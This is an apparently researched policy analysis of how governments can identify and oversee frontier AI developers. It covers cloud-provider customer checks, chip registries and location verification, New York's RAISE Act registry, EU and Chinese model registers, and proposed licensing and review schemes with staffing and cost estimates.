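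Outsiders often don't know who a data center's customers are, and the arrangement between a developer and its cloud provider is frequently secret. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. For DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, which had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s by April 2026, it lists no user or chip owner. Whoever controls that site could perform 10^26 operations on it in about ten days.

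This is the weak point in the third premise. A regulator needs internal records to find out what the chips are doing, and it needs to get them from someone other than the developer if it doesn't want to rely on the developer's word.

### Cloud providers as witnesses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their cloud providers have separate records of how much the two companies use. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks do when people open accounts, and report risky customers to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, went further and proposed that providers keep records, help verify what developers report and cut off customers who break the rules.

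A cloud provider can tell whether a customer has rented enough computing power to train a frontier model without reading the customer's data or code. Its bills show how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives the most compute the customer could have used. A customer with 32,000 connected H100s for 90 days could have trained a 10^26 FLOP model, but one with 500 for the same period could not.

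A customer could split an order among several providers. If four providers each rented out 8,000 H100s, none would see anything unusual, and only an agency that received all four reports could work out the total. The scheme also gives a regulator no independent source of information about Google, Meta or SpaceXAI when they train on their own chips.

American law has moved towards customer identification but has not fully adopted it. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule would not have applied to American developers such as OpenAI. Commerce had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, one of the orders behind the rule.

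That order had also required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. Sastry and colleagues give the cutoff as 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster just under the cutoff could have performed 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in only a month. Companies could therefore have trained a model above that threshold on a much smaller cluster than those they had to declare.

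Attention has since shifted to Chinese customers. The May 2026 article *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found that researchers had a reasonable idea of how many chips China made and bought, but not of how much compute its companies rented abroad. If cloud providers tracked this, they didn't publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its existing controls without some form of customer identification.

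Commerce now has rules on remote access to GPU servers, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) explains that they particularly affect companies that do business in Malaysia and Singapore. These are export rules, however, so a domestic regulator would need a separate power to find out what American developers were renting in Texas.

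The main objection to all such schemes is privacy. A provider that reports how customers use its computers may expose commercial secrets, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a government database of this information would be a prime target for spies. A high cutoff answers much of this objection because few businesses rent enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, which costs about $140 million, so a rule that started there would affect few of them. The objection is stronger against a rule that made providers work out what each job was for, since they would have to look much more closely at what customers run.

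### Registers and location checks for chips

A chip register would record who holds each chip and where, so that officials could compare the list with what they find. According to PolicyRisk, a US Senate version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of every exported chip the act covers and verify the chip's location.

The bill has several versions, which differ mainly in method and timing. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or location checks by ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away.

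CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares the methods and favors pings, followed by physical inspections when the results are suspicious. It recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times, and that an independent party run the servers. The cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but considers its shortcomings significant and neglected.

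Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. Location verification also does not show who is using the chip over the internet.

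The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct fits this account. On 30 November it announced that non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location partly from signal delays. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts.

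Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but this point doesn't require any. The version Rehman read, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would also give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, whereas the Senate version allowed 180 days.

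None of this was law in early December 2026. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The Act covers chips that leave the United States. Most of the leading developers' chips never do, so the Act would help officials find an unknown developer abroad far more than it would help them supervise the known ones at home.

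The list of firms to oversee would still be short if it included chip sellers and cloud providers. The five leading developers, the four American chip designers in the table and the five cloud providers belong to 11 corporate groups, because Google appears three times and Amazon twice. The smaller cloud companies are harder to list, and a developer that wanted to hide its work would use them.

### Smuggled chips

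CSET calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching China illegally, but the volume is unknown. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing in December 2026. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's products, helped divert sensitive AI technology to China. The Business Times reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

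The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If they were all H100s in one place, 140,000 chips could support four runs of 10^26 FLOP at a time, each lasting 90 days. Even 10,000 could support three runs of 10^25 FLOP. These are upper limits, because smugglers sell to many buyers, some of whom will use the chips to serve customers rather than train models.

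The median is less than 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide. A regulator could therefore register almost all of the world's chips and still miss enough to train a model above either threshold.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might avoid attention by using many small data centres instead of a large one. This is difficult because chips that train a model together normally exchange updates at every step, which requires very fast connections. But newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before they combine their results.

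Leading developers already train models across several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre at once, using an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This barely affects how easily a regulator can detect a run, because the sites are large and the company that runs them is well known. But the regulator can't assume that the capacity of the largest site limits the size of the largest run.

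Training over the ordinary internet has produced much smaller models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines in several countries, using at most 112 H100s at a time. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/170 of the EU's threshold and 1/1,700 of California's.

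Training on scattered chips could catch up with training in large data centres. Developers now put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which suits scattered chips better than pre-training does because each machine can run the model on tasks independently and send back only the results. But 32,000 H100s in groups of 100 would occupy 320 sites, each of which needs staff, power and a supplier willing to sell it chips. A developer that wanted to hide a large run today would find it easier to rent part of a large data centre in another company's name.

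## Registration of frontier developers

A developer that rents computing power under another company's name is hard for a regulator to find. A registration law requires developers to identify themselves. New York and Illinois will require this of the largest developers from 1 January 2027.

A register of frontier developers gives officials a named person to call when something goes wrong, an address for legal demands, a record of who owns each firm, and a list of companies that can share the cost of oversight. Officials don't need it to identify well-known developers such as Google, and it doesn't tell them whether a model is safe.

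### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law resembles California's SB 53, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's register of developers among the main differences. Only large frontier developers, those that meet both the compute test and the $500 million revenue test, have to register.

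Under section 1428, such a firm may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the costs, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out. The statement must give:

- the developer's name and every other name it does business under
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
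- its owners, above a certain size of stake
- three contacts, so that officials can reach someone

The firm must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

The rule on owners depends on whether the firm, or its ultimate parent, is privately held or publicly traded. A privately held firm must list everyone who has a stake of 5% or more, or had one in the past five years. A publicly traded firm must list only owners of 50% or more, so it could leave out an investor with 40%. This omission matters less because American securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a publicly traded company disclose their stakes.

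The list of required contents leaves out the firm's models, their training compute and the data centres where it trains them, so as the statute stands, the register helps with identifiability but does almost nothing for observability. The office that runs the register could probably ask for more, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the version of the act published by the New York State Senate also lets the office write rules.

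The registration requirement also covers fewer firms than the rest of the act. Every frontier developer, including a laboratory with no revenue, must report serious safety incidents to the office, but only large developers must register. The office may therefore not know the names of some firms that must report to it.

The revenue test also delays registration for some companies. Suppose a company starts training its first model above 10^26 FLOP in March 2027. If it had $600 million in revenue in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer when training begins and must have filed by then. If it had $400 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, it does not have to register until January 2028, even though it might have released the model months earlier.

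### The portal

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The state's announcement gave large developers until 1 January 2027 to register but named no registrants. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) pointed out two days later that the portal is behind a login. The statute requires DIGIT to publish a list of the firms that have filed, so the names should eventually become public.

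The list of registered developers will probably be short. The five developers with the most computing power all have more than enough revenue to qualify, counting affiliates, and at least three of them have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A few other large companies may have passed 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it.

DIGIT is new, and its staff is large enough to keep a list of eight developers but too small to find out what they are doing. It made its first full-time hire in September, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (WRFA, 2026) reports that Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law and that more full-time hires would follow within weeks or months.

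### Is the filing already a licence?

New York's requirement resembles licensing because no firm may operate a model without a current filing. But a licensing authority can refuse an applicant whose paperwork is complete, whereas a firm meets New York's requirement by submitting accurate information and paying. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no test of competence or safety to apply, and no stated power to reject a complete statement or to revoke one after a firm behaves badly.

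The consequences of ignoring the law also differ. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus the assessments it owes. Anthropic has recently spent more than $1,000 a second on computing and infrastructure. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a document the act requires, presumably including this filing. The act does not let DIGIT order a firm to switch off an unregistered model.

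Still, the prohibition may matter more than the penalty. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law, and a company that openly operated without a filing would be an easy target. The company's lawyers might dispute the act's wording, though, because the penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* repeats the phrase. Both legislatures almost certainly meant a large developer's frontier model.

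New York's register could become a licensing scheme if DIGIT demanded safety evidence in the disclosure statement and treated weak evidence as an incomplete filing. But the section governing the statement is about names and owners, so a developer would have good grounds to challenge that demand in court. Licensing is more likely to come through new legislation. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how developers build models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit computing power.

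### Dividing the bill

Large frontier developers must pay the whole cost of administering New York's act, in "pro rata shares". If the office cost $10 million a year and the shares were equal, each developer would pay $1.25 million if 8 were registered and $250,000 if 40 were.

| Registrants | Share of $10 million | Share if one firm leaves | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2 million | $2.5 million | 25% |
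| 8 | $1.25 million | $1.43 million | 14% |
| 40 | $250,000 | $256,000 | 2.6% |

The act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If DIGIT based them on revenue, a corporate group that earned half the registrants' total would pay $5 million.

The $10 million cost would probably also rise as the list grows. Keeping a register costs about the same for 8 firms as for 40, but reading safety reports costs more with each added firm. Suppose the office has $6 million in fixed costs and spends another $500,000 on each firm. Eight firms would still pay $1.25 million each. With 40 firms, the office would cost $26 million, and each firm would pay $650,000.

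None of these sums is a serious burden. With eight registrants, a firm just over the revenue threshold of $500 million a year would pay 0.25% of its revenue. The small number of firms is a bigger problem than the cost. If one of the eight refuses to pay while it fights the assessment in court, the office is missing an eighth of its income. Eight firms can also easily agree to oppose a larger budget. If DIGIT hired another specialist for $250,000, each firm would pay a trivial $31,000 or so more, but the firms might object to the extra scrutiny.

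Illinois law lets the state agency charge firms for its estimated costs in the current year plus any deficit from earlier years. Illinois also requires firms to renew their registration every year, while New York requires it every two years. The two registers are otherwise nearly identical, and a developer active in both states will file and pay twice.

### The EU's list of models

The EU's register is organised by model, whereas a developer's filing in New York might never mention a given model. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so a firm that intends to sell its model in the EU may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

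When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can contest the classification by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as a systemic risk and the heavier duties apply. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can request reconsideration six months or more after the decision, but it must give new reasons.

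This leaves the Commission to decide which rules apply, a decision New York's office does not make. A provider still does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for the first list, and the Commission had apparently not published one by the end of 2025. The list would help outsiders by settling many of the borderline cases that Epoch AI could not, without revealing any developer's exact training compute.

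### A short American list and a long Chinese one

From October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and on very large computing clusters. President Biden issued the order under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to give notice each quarter if they planned a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. Commerce would then have sent them questions about their security, their safety testing and who held the model's weights.

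Commerce estimated that the rule would reach no more than 15 companies. That figure includes owners of large clusters that might never train a frontier model, so the number of developers would have been smaller. The estimate therefore supports the claim that a regulator has few firms to oversee, even counting the developers' suppliers.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have given officials much more information than New York's law will, including advance notice of training runs. But the rule rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked before the department had finalised the rule. New York's requirement is in a statute, so removing it would require the state legislature to repeal section 1428, or Congress or a court to override it.

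China's list is much longer because it registers services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025. Applications that only call a registered model go through a lighter local process.

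China's filing requirement works more like a licence than New York's does. Providers must assess a service's safety before offering it to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, on matters such as political content and discrimination, and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Officials can delay a service that does badly.

| Register | What must be filed | When | Can officials say no? | Number covered |
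|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Firm, owners, contacts | Before operating, then every two years | No stated power | Probably fewer than 10 firms |
| EU | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks | Only to a request for exemption | Tens of models at most in 2025 |
| Proposed US rule | Planned training runs and clusters | Quarterly | No | At most 15 firms |
| China | Public AI service | Before public launch | Yes, in practice | 346 services by March 2025 |

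A longer list does not necessarily give officials more information about the frontier. By public estimates, only about four Chinese developers had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Their chatbots would be among the 346 entries, along with hundreds of less capable services. These measures would not require a Chinese laboratory to file if it trained a very large model and kept it private.

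### Finding a firm that does not file

All these schemes depend on firms coming forward, and in New York a firm that considered only the money might not. If it were one of eight registrants, filing would cost it $1.25 million a year. If it stayed silent for a year and DIGIT caught it, it would owe the same $1.25 million plus $365,000 in daily penalties, or about $1.6 million. Staying silent is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 77%. With 40 registrants, each firm's share of the bill is smaller and that threshold falls to 41%, so a fixed daily penalty deters firms least when there are few registrants.

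If a firm that was caught also had to pay the attorney general's full $1 million penalty for a first violation, not filing would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught was below 48%. For well-known developers, that chance is much closer to 100%, and the harm to their reputation from a public dispute over a missing form would far outweigh any savings. The firms most likely not to file are those that outsiders would not think to check, such as a foreign company with customers in New York, or a bank or retailer that trains one very large model for its own use.

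To show that such a firm should have registered, officials must prove both its revenue and its training compute. The accounts of the firm and its affiliates will normally show the revenue, but compute is harder to prove. Given the usual error in Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores, a model that it puts at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP could easily have taken anything from 0.7 to 3.3 × 10^26. Such an estimate justifies writing to the firm but is too uncertain to win a hearing. The RAISE Act itself gives DIGIT no power to inspect a data centre or demand training records from a firm that has not filed.

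Some of a firm's employees know how many chips a training run used. In September 2026 the New York attorney general's office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, Spangler reports. In November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit's investigators could follow up a tip from such an employee.

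Competitors also have a reason to help. If eight firms split a $10 million annual bill equally and DIGIT finds a ninth, each of the eight saves about $139,000 a year. They also compete with the unregistered firm for chips and researchers, so they may hear of a large training run before officials do.

DIGIT could also compare its list with other governments' records. A firm that has registered in Illinois, or notified the European Commission of a model far above 10^26 FLOP, should be able to explain why it has not registered in New York. Cloud providers' records would be even more useful if a law gave state officials access to them, because officials could use them to find developers that appear on no list.

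## Licences for training and release

Under a licensing law, a developer would need official approval to train or release a model, and officials could refuse. A developer registered in New York needs no such approval. The United States has no licensing law for AI, but several proposals would create one or something close to it.

### What a government could license

A government could require a licence to train a model, to release it, or to be a frontier developer. An official deciding whether a firm may train a model has nothing to test yet, so the decision depends on the firm's plans, its security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. Officials can test the model when the firm applies to release it, but by then someone may have stolen it, or the firm may have been using it internally for months.

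A licence for a firm would cover every model it makes. The regulator would judge the firm's security, staff and management, and could stop all its frontier work by withdrawing the licence. The regulator would learn less about any particular model than if it licensed each one separately.

Leading firms can now train models so quickly that approving each run separately looks impractical. OpenAI could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours if it used all its chips, and a 90-day review would take 54 times as long. Licensing firms instead of runs avoids this problem, because the regulator would need to make a decision about each of five or eight firms only every year or two.

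### What Anderljung and colleagues proposed

Anderljung and colleagues start with the licence to release. A developer would get it, and keep it, by showing that it meets a set of safety standards. The standards they sketch allow for more than a yes or a no:

- If tests find no severe risk, the model needs no extra restrictions.
- If the results are inconclusive, the developer limits who can obtain the model's weights and monitors it for perhaps 12 months.
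- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer releases the model with safeguards, such as identity checks on users.
- If nobody can reliably contain a severe risk, the developer keeps the model secure and unreleased, and considers deleting it.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to train may also be necessary, since thieves can take a model before its release and some models are never sold. To get one, a firm might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new run. American law already requires permission this early in a few fields. Most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling them, pass security checks and accept inspections. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues leave open whether a licence should cover the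 firm or the activity.

They consider licensing justified only if there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. In 2023, they thought licensing the models of the time could be excessive.

The evidence of possible harm is much stronger now that freely available models can build working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000. It is harder to judge whether lighter regulation is inadequate, because some of it, such as registration in New York and Illinois, has not started.

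### The approval process in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed plan for licensing individual models, adapting the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft types. The plan would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeds some large threshold.

1. **Before training**, the firm applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to develop, and the regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
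2. **During training**, the regulator monitors the run. It also draws up the certification basis, a list of everything the model must satisfy before release, while the firm plans a set of experiments to demonstrate each item.
3. **After training**, the firm carries out the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and compares them with the list.
4. **At approval**, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the firm may legally release the model, and instructions for keeping it safe.
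5. **After release**, the firm has to maintain the safety and security measures in those instructions.

One item on the list might be that the model gives a novice no significant help in growing a dangerous virus. The firm could plan to test this by having some novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model and others with only a search engine. If the group with the model did much better, the model would fail that item, and the firm would have to add safeguards and repeat the test.

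*Certified Safe* names five obstacles to licensing. A firm might use an unapproved model internally. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable experiments to test every requirement that might be on it. A compute threshold may be a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the process could slow American innovation. The missing list and experiments are the most serious problem, because without them an approval means very little. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends that regulators and researchers start on both well before any licensing law takes effect.

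Another difficulty with the second stage is that the regulator and the firm would have only the length of a training run, which could be a few days, to agree on the requirements the model must meet. They would have to do this work before training or let it delay the release.

### How many reviewers it would take

*Certified Safe* counts the small pool of models as one of the reasons why approval could work. Suppose that eight firms each have four major releases a year, and that a team of ten spends 90 days on each. The number of staff needed is:

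reviews per year × people per team × (days per review ÷ days in the year)

Eight firms require 32 reviews a year. If each review occupies a team of ten for 90 days, that takes 32 × 10 × (90 ÷ 365), or about 79 people. Forty firms require 160 reviews, which take about 395 people. Rounded up to whole teams, the regulator needs 80 people for eight firms or 400 for 40.

| | 8 firms | 40 firms |
|---|---|---|
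| Reviews a year | 32 | 160 |
| Staff, if a review takes 90 calendar days | 80 | 400 |
| Staff, if it takes 90 working days out of 220 a year | 131 | 655 |
| Staff, if it takes 90 calendar days and releases come at random | 130 | 500 |

The first staffing figure assumes that a new application arrives just as each team finishes its last one. The bottom row drops that assumption and shows how many teams the regulator needs to avoid a queue 95% of the time. With eight firms, an average of eight reviews are open at once, but the number often rises to 12 or 13, so the regulator needs about 60% more staff than the first figure. With 40 firms, it needs 25% more, because the total workload is larger but more even.

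An agency of 130 people is feasible, though its staff would need skills that developers also want. At $250,000 a person, 80 reviewers would cost $20 million a year, or $625,000 per review. That is less than half a percent of the $140 million it costs to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

The number of reviews depends heavily on what counts as a major release. OpenAI alone released four record-setting models in less than five months, so a rule that covered every new variant could easily double the number. Requiring a licence to train each model would double it again.

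Any licensing law also has to specify what happens if officials don't decide in time. The first American law on new drugs, passed in 1938, gave the government 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. *Certified Safe* says Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster. If models are approved by default when the deadline passes, an understaffed agency lets dangerous ones through, but if they are refused by default, its backlog holds up every firm.

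A 90-day wait is also long for this industry. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. If American officials had held Fable 5.1 for 90 days, anyone could have downloaded a similar model almost four weeks before Anthropic could sell its own. The hold might have delayed Moonshot too if it had learned from Anthropic's released models, but a review of that length could still erase most of the leaders' advantage over developers the regulator can't reach.

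### Judging each case or applying fixed rules

A regulator can ask each firm to argue that its model is safe, or it can specify the tests a model must pass. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. A principle might require only that frontier systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear what developers must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce.

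Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how firms apply them, and moving towards rules over time. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new, so a detailed rulebook written now would probably contain mistakes. They also think developers are best placed to invent better safety practices but have interests that differ from the public's. On this account, regulators know too little to write good rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate.

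This argument is about knowledge, but whether a government has the resources for the approach depends on the number of firms. With eight firms and four releases each, a reviewer can spend weeks examining why a developer believes its safeguards will work. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. That is reasonable for companies the size of Google, but much less so for the thirtieth or fortieth firm on a longer list, which might have only a few lawyers.

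A regulator with 160 reviews to do would be under pressure to use standard tests. If these reduced each review to three people for 30 days, the regulator would need about 40 staff to oversee 40 firms, half as many as it would need to review eight firms case by case. But a shortage of staff could lead it to adopt fixed tests before anyone knows which tests are good.

Judging each case individually has drawbacks even when there are few firms. Officials have little precedent to go on, and a company whose model they reject can point to a rival's approval and allege favouritism. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, but it might reveal trade secrets or describe a dangerous ability in enough detail to help someone misuse it.

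### Would licences keep the number of firms small?

The main objection to licensing is that it would protect the companies that already lead. In full, the argument runs:

1. A licence raises the cost of entering the market.
2. The leading firms help to write its terms.
3. They favour terms that they can meet and newcomers can't.
4. The number of firms then stays small because of the rule.

If this is right, the small number of firms is a poor reason for licensing, because licensing would help keep the number small.

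The first premise is true, but the fee is the smallest part of the cost, and waiting is much more expensive. A start-up that rents 32,000 H100s at $2 an hour pays $138 million over a 90-day review, about as much as it paid to train the model. Google could use its chips to serve customers during the review, but a company with no product could use them only for its next experiments.

Supporters of licensing reply that it can be designed to limit the burden on smaller firms. A high compute threshold exempts every firm below it. An exemption for firms with little revenue covers some above it, and fees based on size make the licence cheaper for smaller firms that still need one. Anderljung and colleagues would also have the government subsidise smaller developers' compliance costs.

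All these replies address the first premise, and only partly. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP doesn't help a firm trying to enter the frontier, because that is the point at which it needs a licence. Lower fees don't shorten the wait. Revenue exemptions do remove it, but Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million exemptions in existing laws free them from higher compliance costs. An exemption is also riskier in a licensing law than in a registration law, because a laboratory with no product and one of the largest models in the world could release it without permission. A fixed deadline for licensing decisions would help newcomers more than any of these measures.

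None of the replies addresses the second premise, and recent evidence supports it. Anthropic drafted its own federal safety bill, though it agreed to change the bill once the text became public (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting this kind of influence by consulting a wide range of groups, relying on independent experts, moving officials between roles and making them wait before they join a company they regulated. Waiting periods are hard to impose when the regulator oversees only a few firms, because many of the people who can assess a frontier model have worked for one of those firms or hope to.

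The third premise is weaker, since a company that helps write the rules may make them lenient. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A rule this lenient benefits newcomers as well as Anthropic.

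The cost of training explains why so few firms have reached the frontier so far, since the five leaders got there without any American licence. Licensing would matter more later, when cheaper chips let many more firms afford a 10^26 FLOP run. A licence with a fixed threshold might then keep those firms out, so the objection to licensing gets stronger the longer a legislature leaves the threshold unchanged.

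### The White House framework

The closest thing to a federal licence in 2026 is an officially voluntary review. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that security agencies would get early access to models with strong cyber abilities but no authority to approve or block a launch. At 32 releases a year, 30-day reviews would keep three teams of ten busy.

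The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin to use them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

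Shortly before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. The doubt is reasonable, since Americans for Responsible Innovation has complained that the administration regularly prevents releases anyway. If officials can stop a launch informally, developers face something like a licensing requirement, without the published standards, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally contain.

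Outsiders cannot tell exactly which firms the framework covers, because its definition of a frontier model is also secret. Tech Times names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as likely participants, and the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that large companies have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Although the framework issues no licences, this gives the large companies a head start in meeting its standards, which is the effect critics fear from licensing.

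### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a binding law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the whole industry advances. He opposes stopping or pausing development altogether.

Government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its commercial release and also "internal frontier training/deployments" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). It would do so through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

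A licensing rule makes a firm wait for officials' approval, whereas a power to block lets it go ahead unless they object. Blocking takes fewer staff because officials can concentrate on the models with the most worrying test results, but if they miss a problem, the model goes ahead.

The speed limit would work more like a licence, but with a fixed wait instead of a decision. A firm with a significantly more capable model would have to wait a set period before using it to improve future models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has so far imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

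The plan would bind all frontier AI companies, since Amodei argues that one defector is enough to endanger the public. The number of companies covered depends on the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a handful of firms, nearly all of them among the five leaders. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's earlier draft would have covered at least seven American developers by mid-2025, including Nvidia and Inflection.

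Leading companies disagree about which powers the government should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two proposals from the middle of that year. OpenAI's included an evaluator that could not block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that by December leaders at both companies were asking for strict limits.

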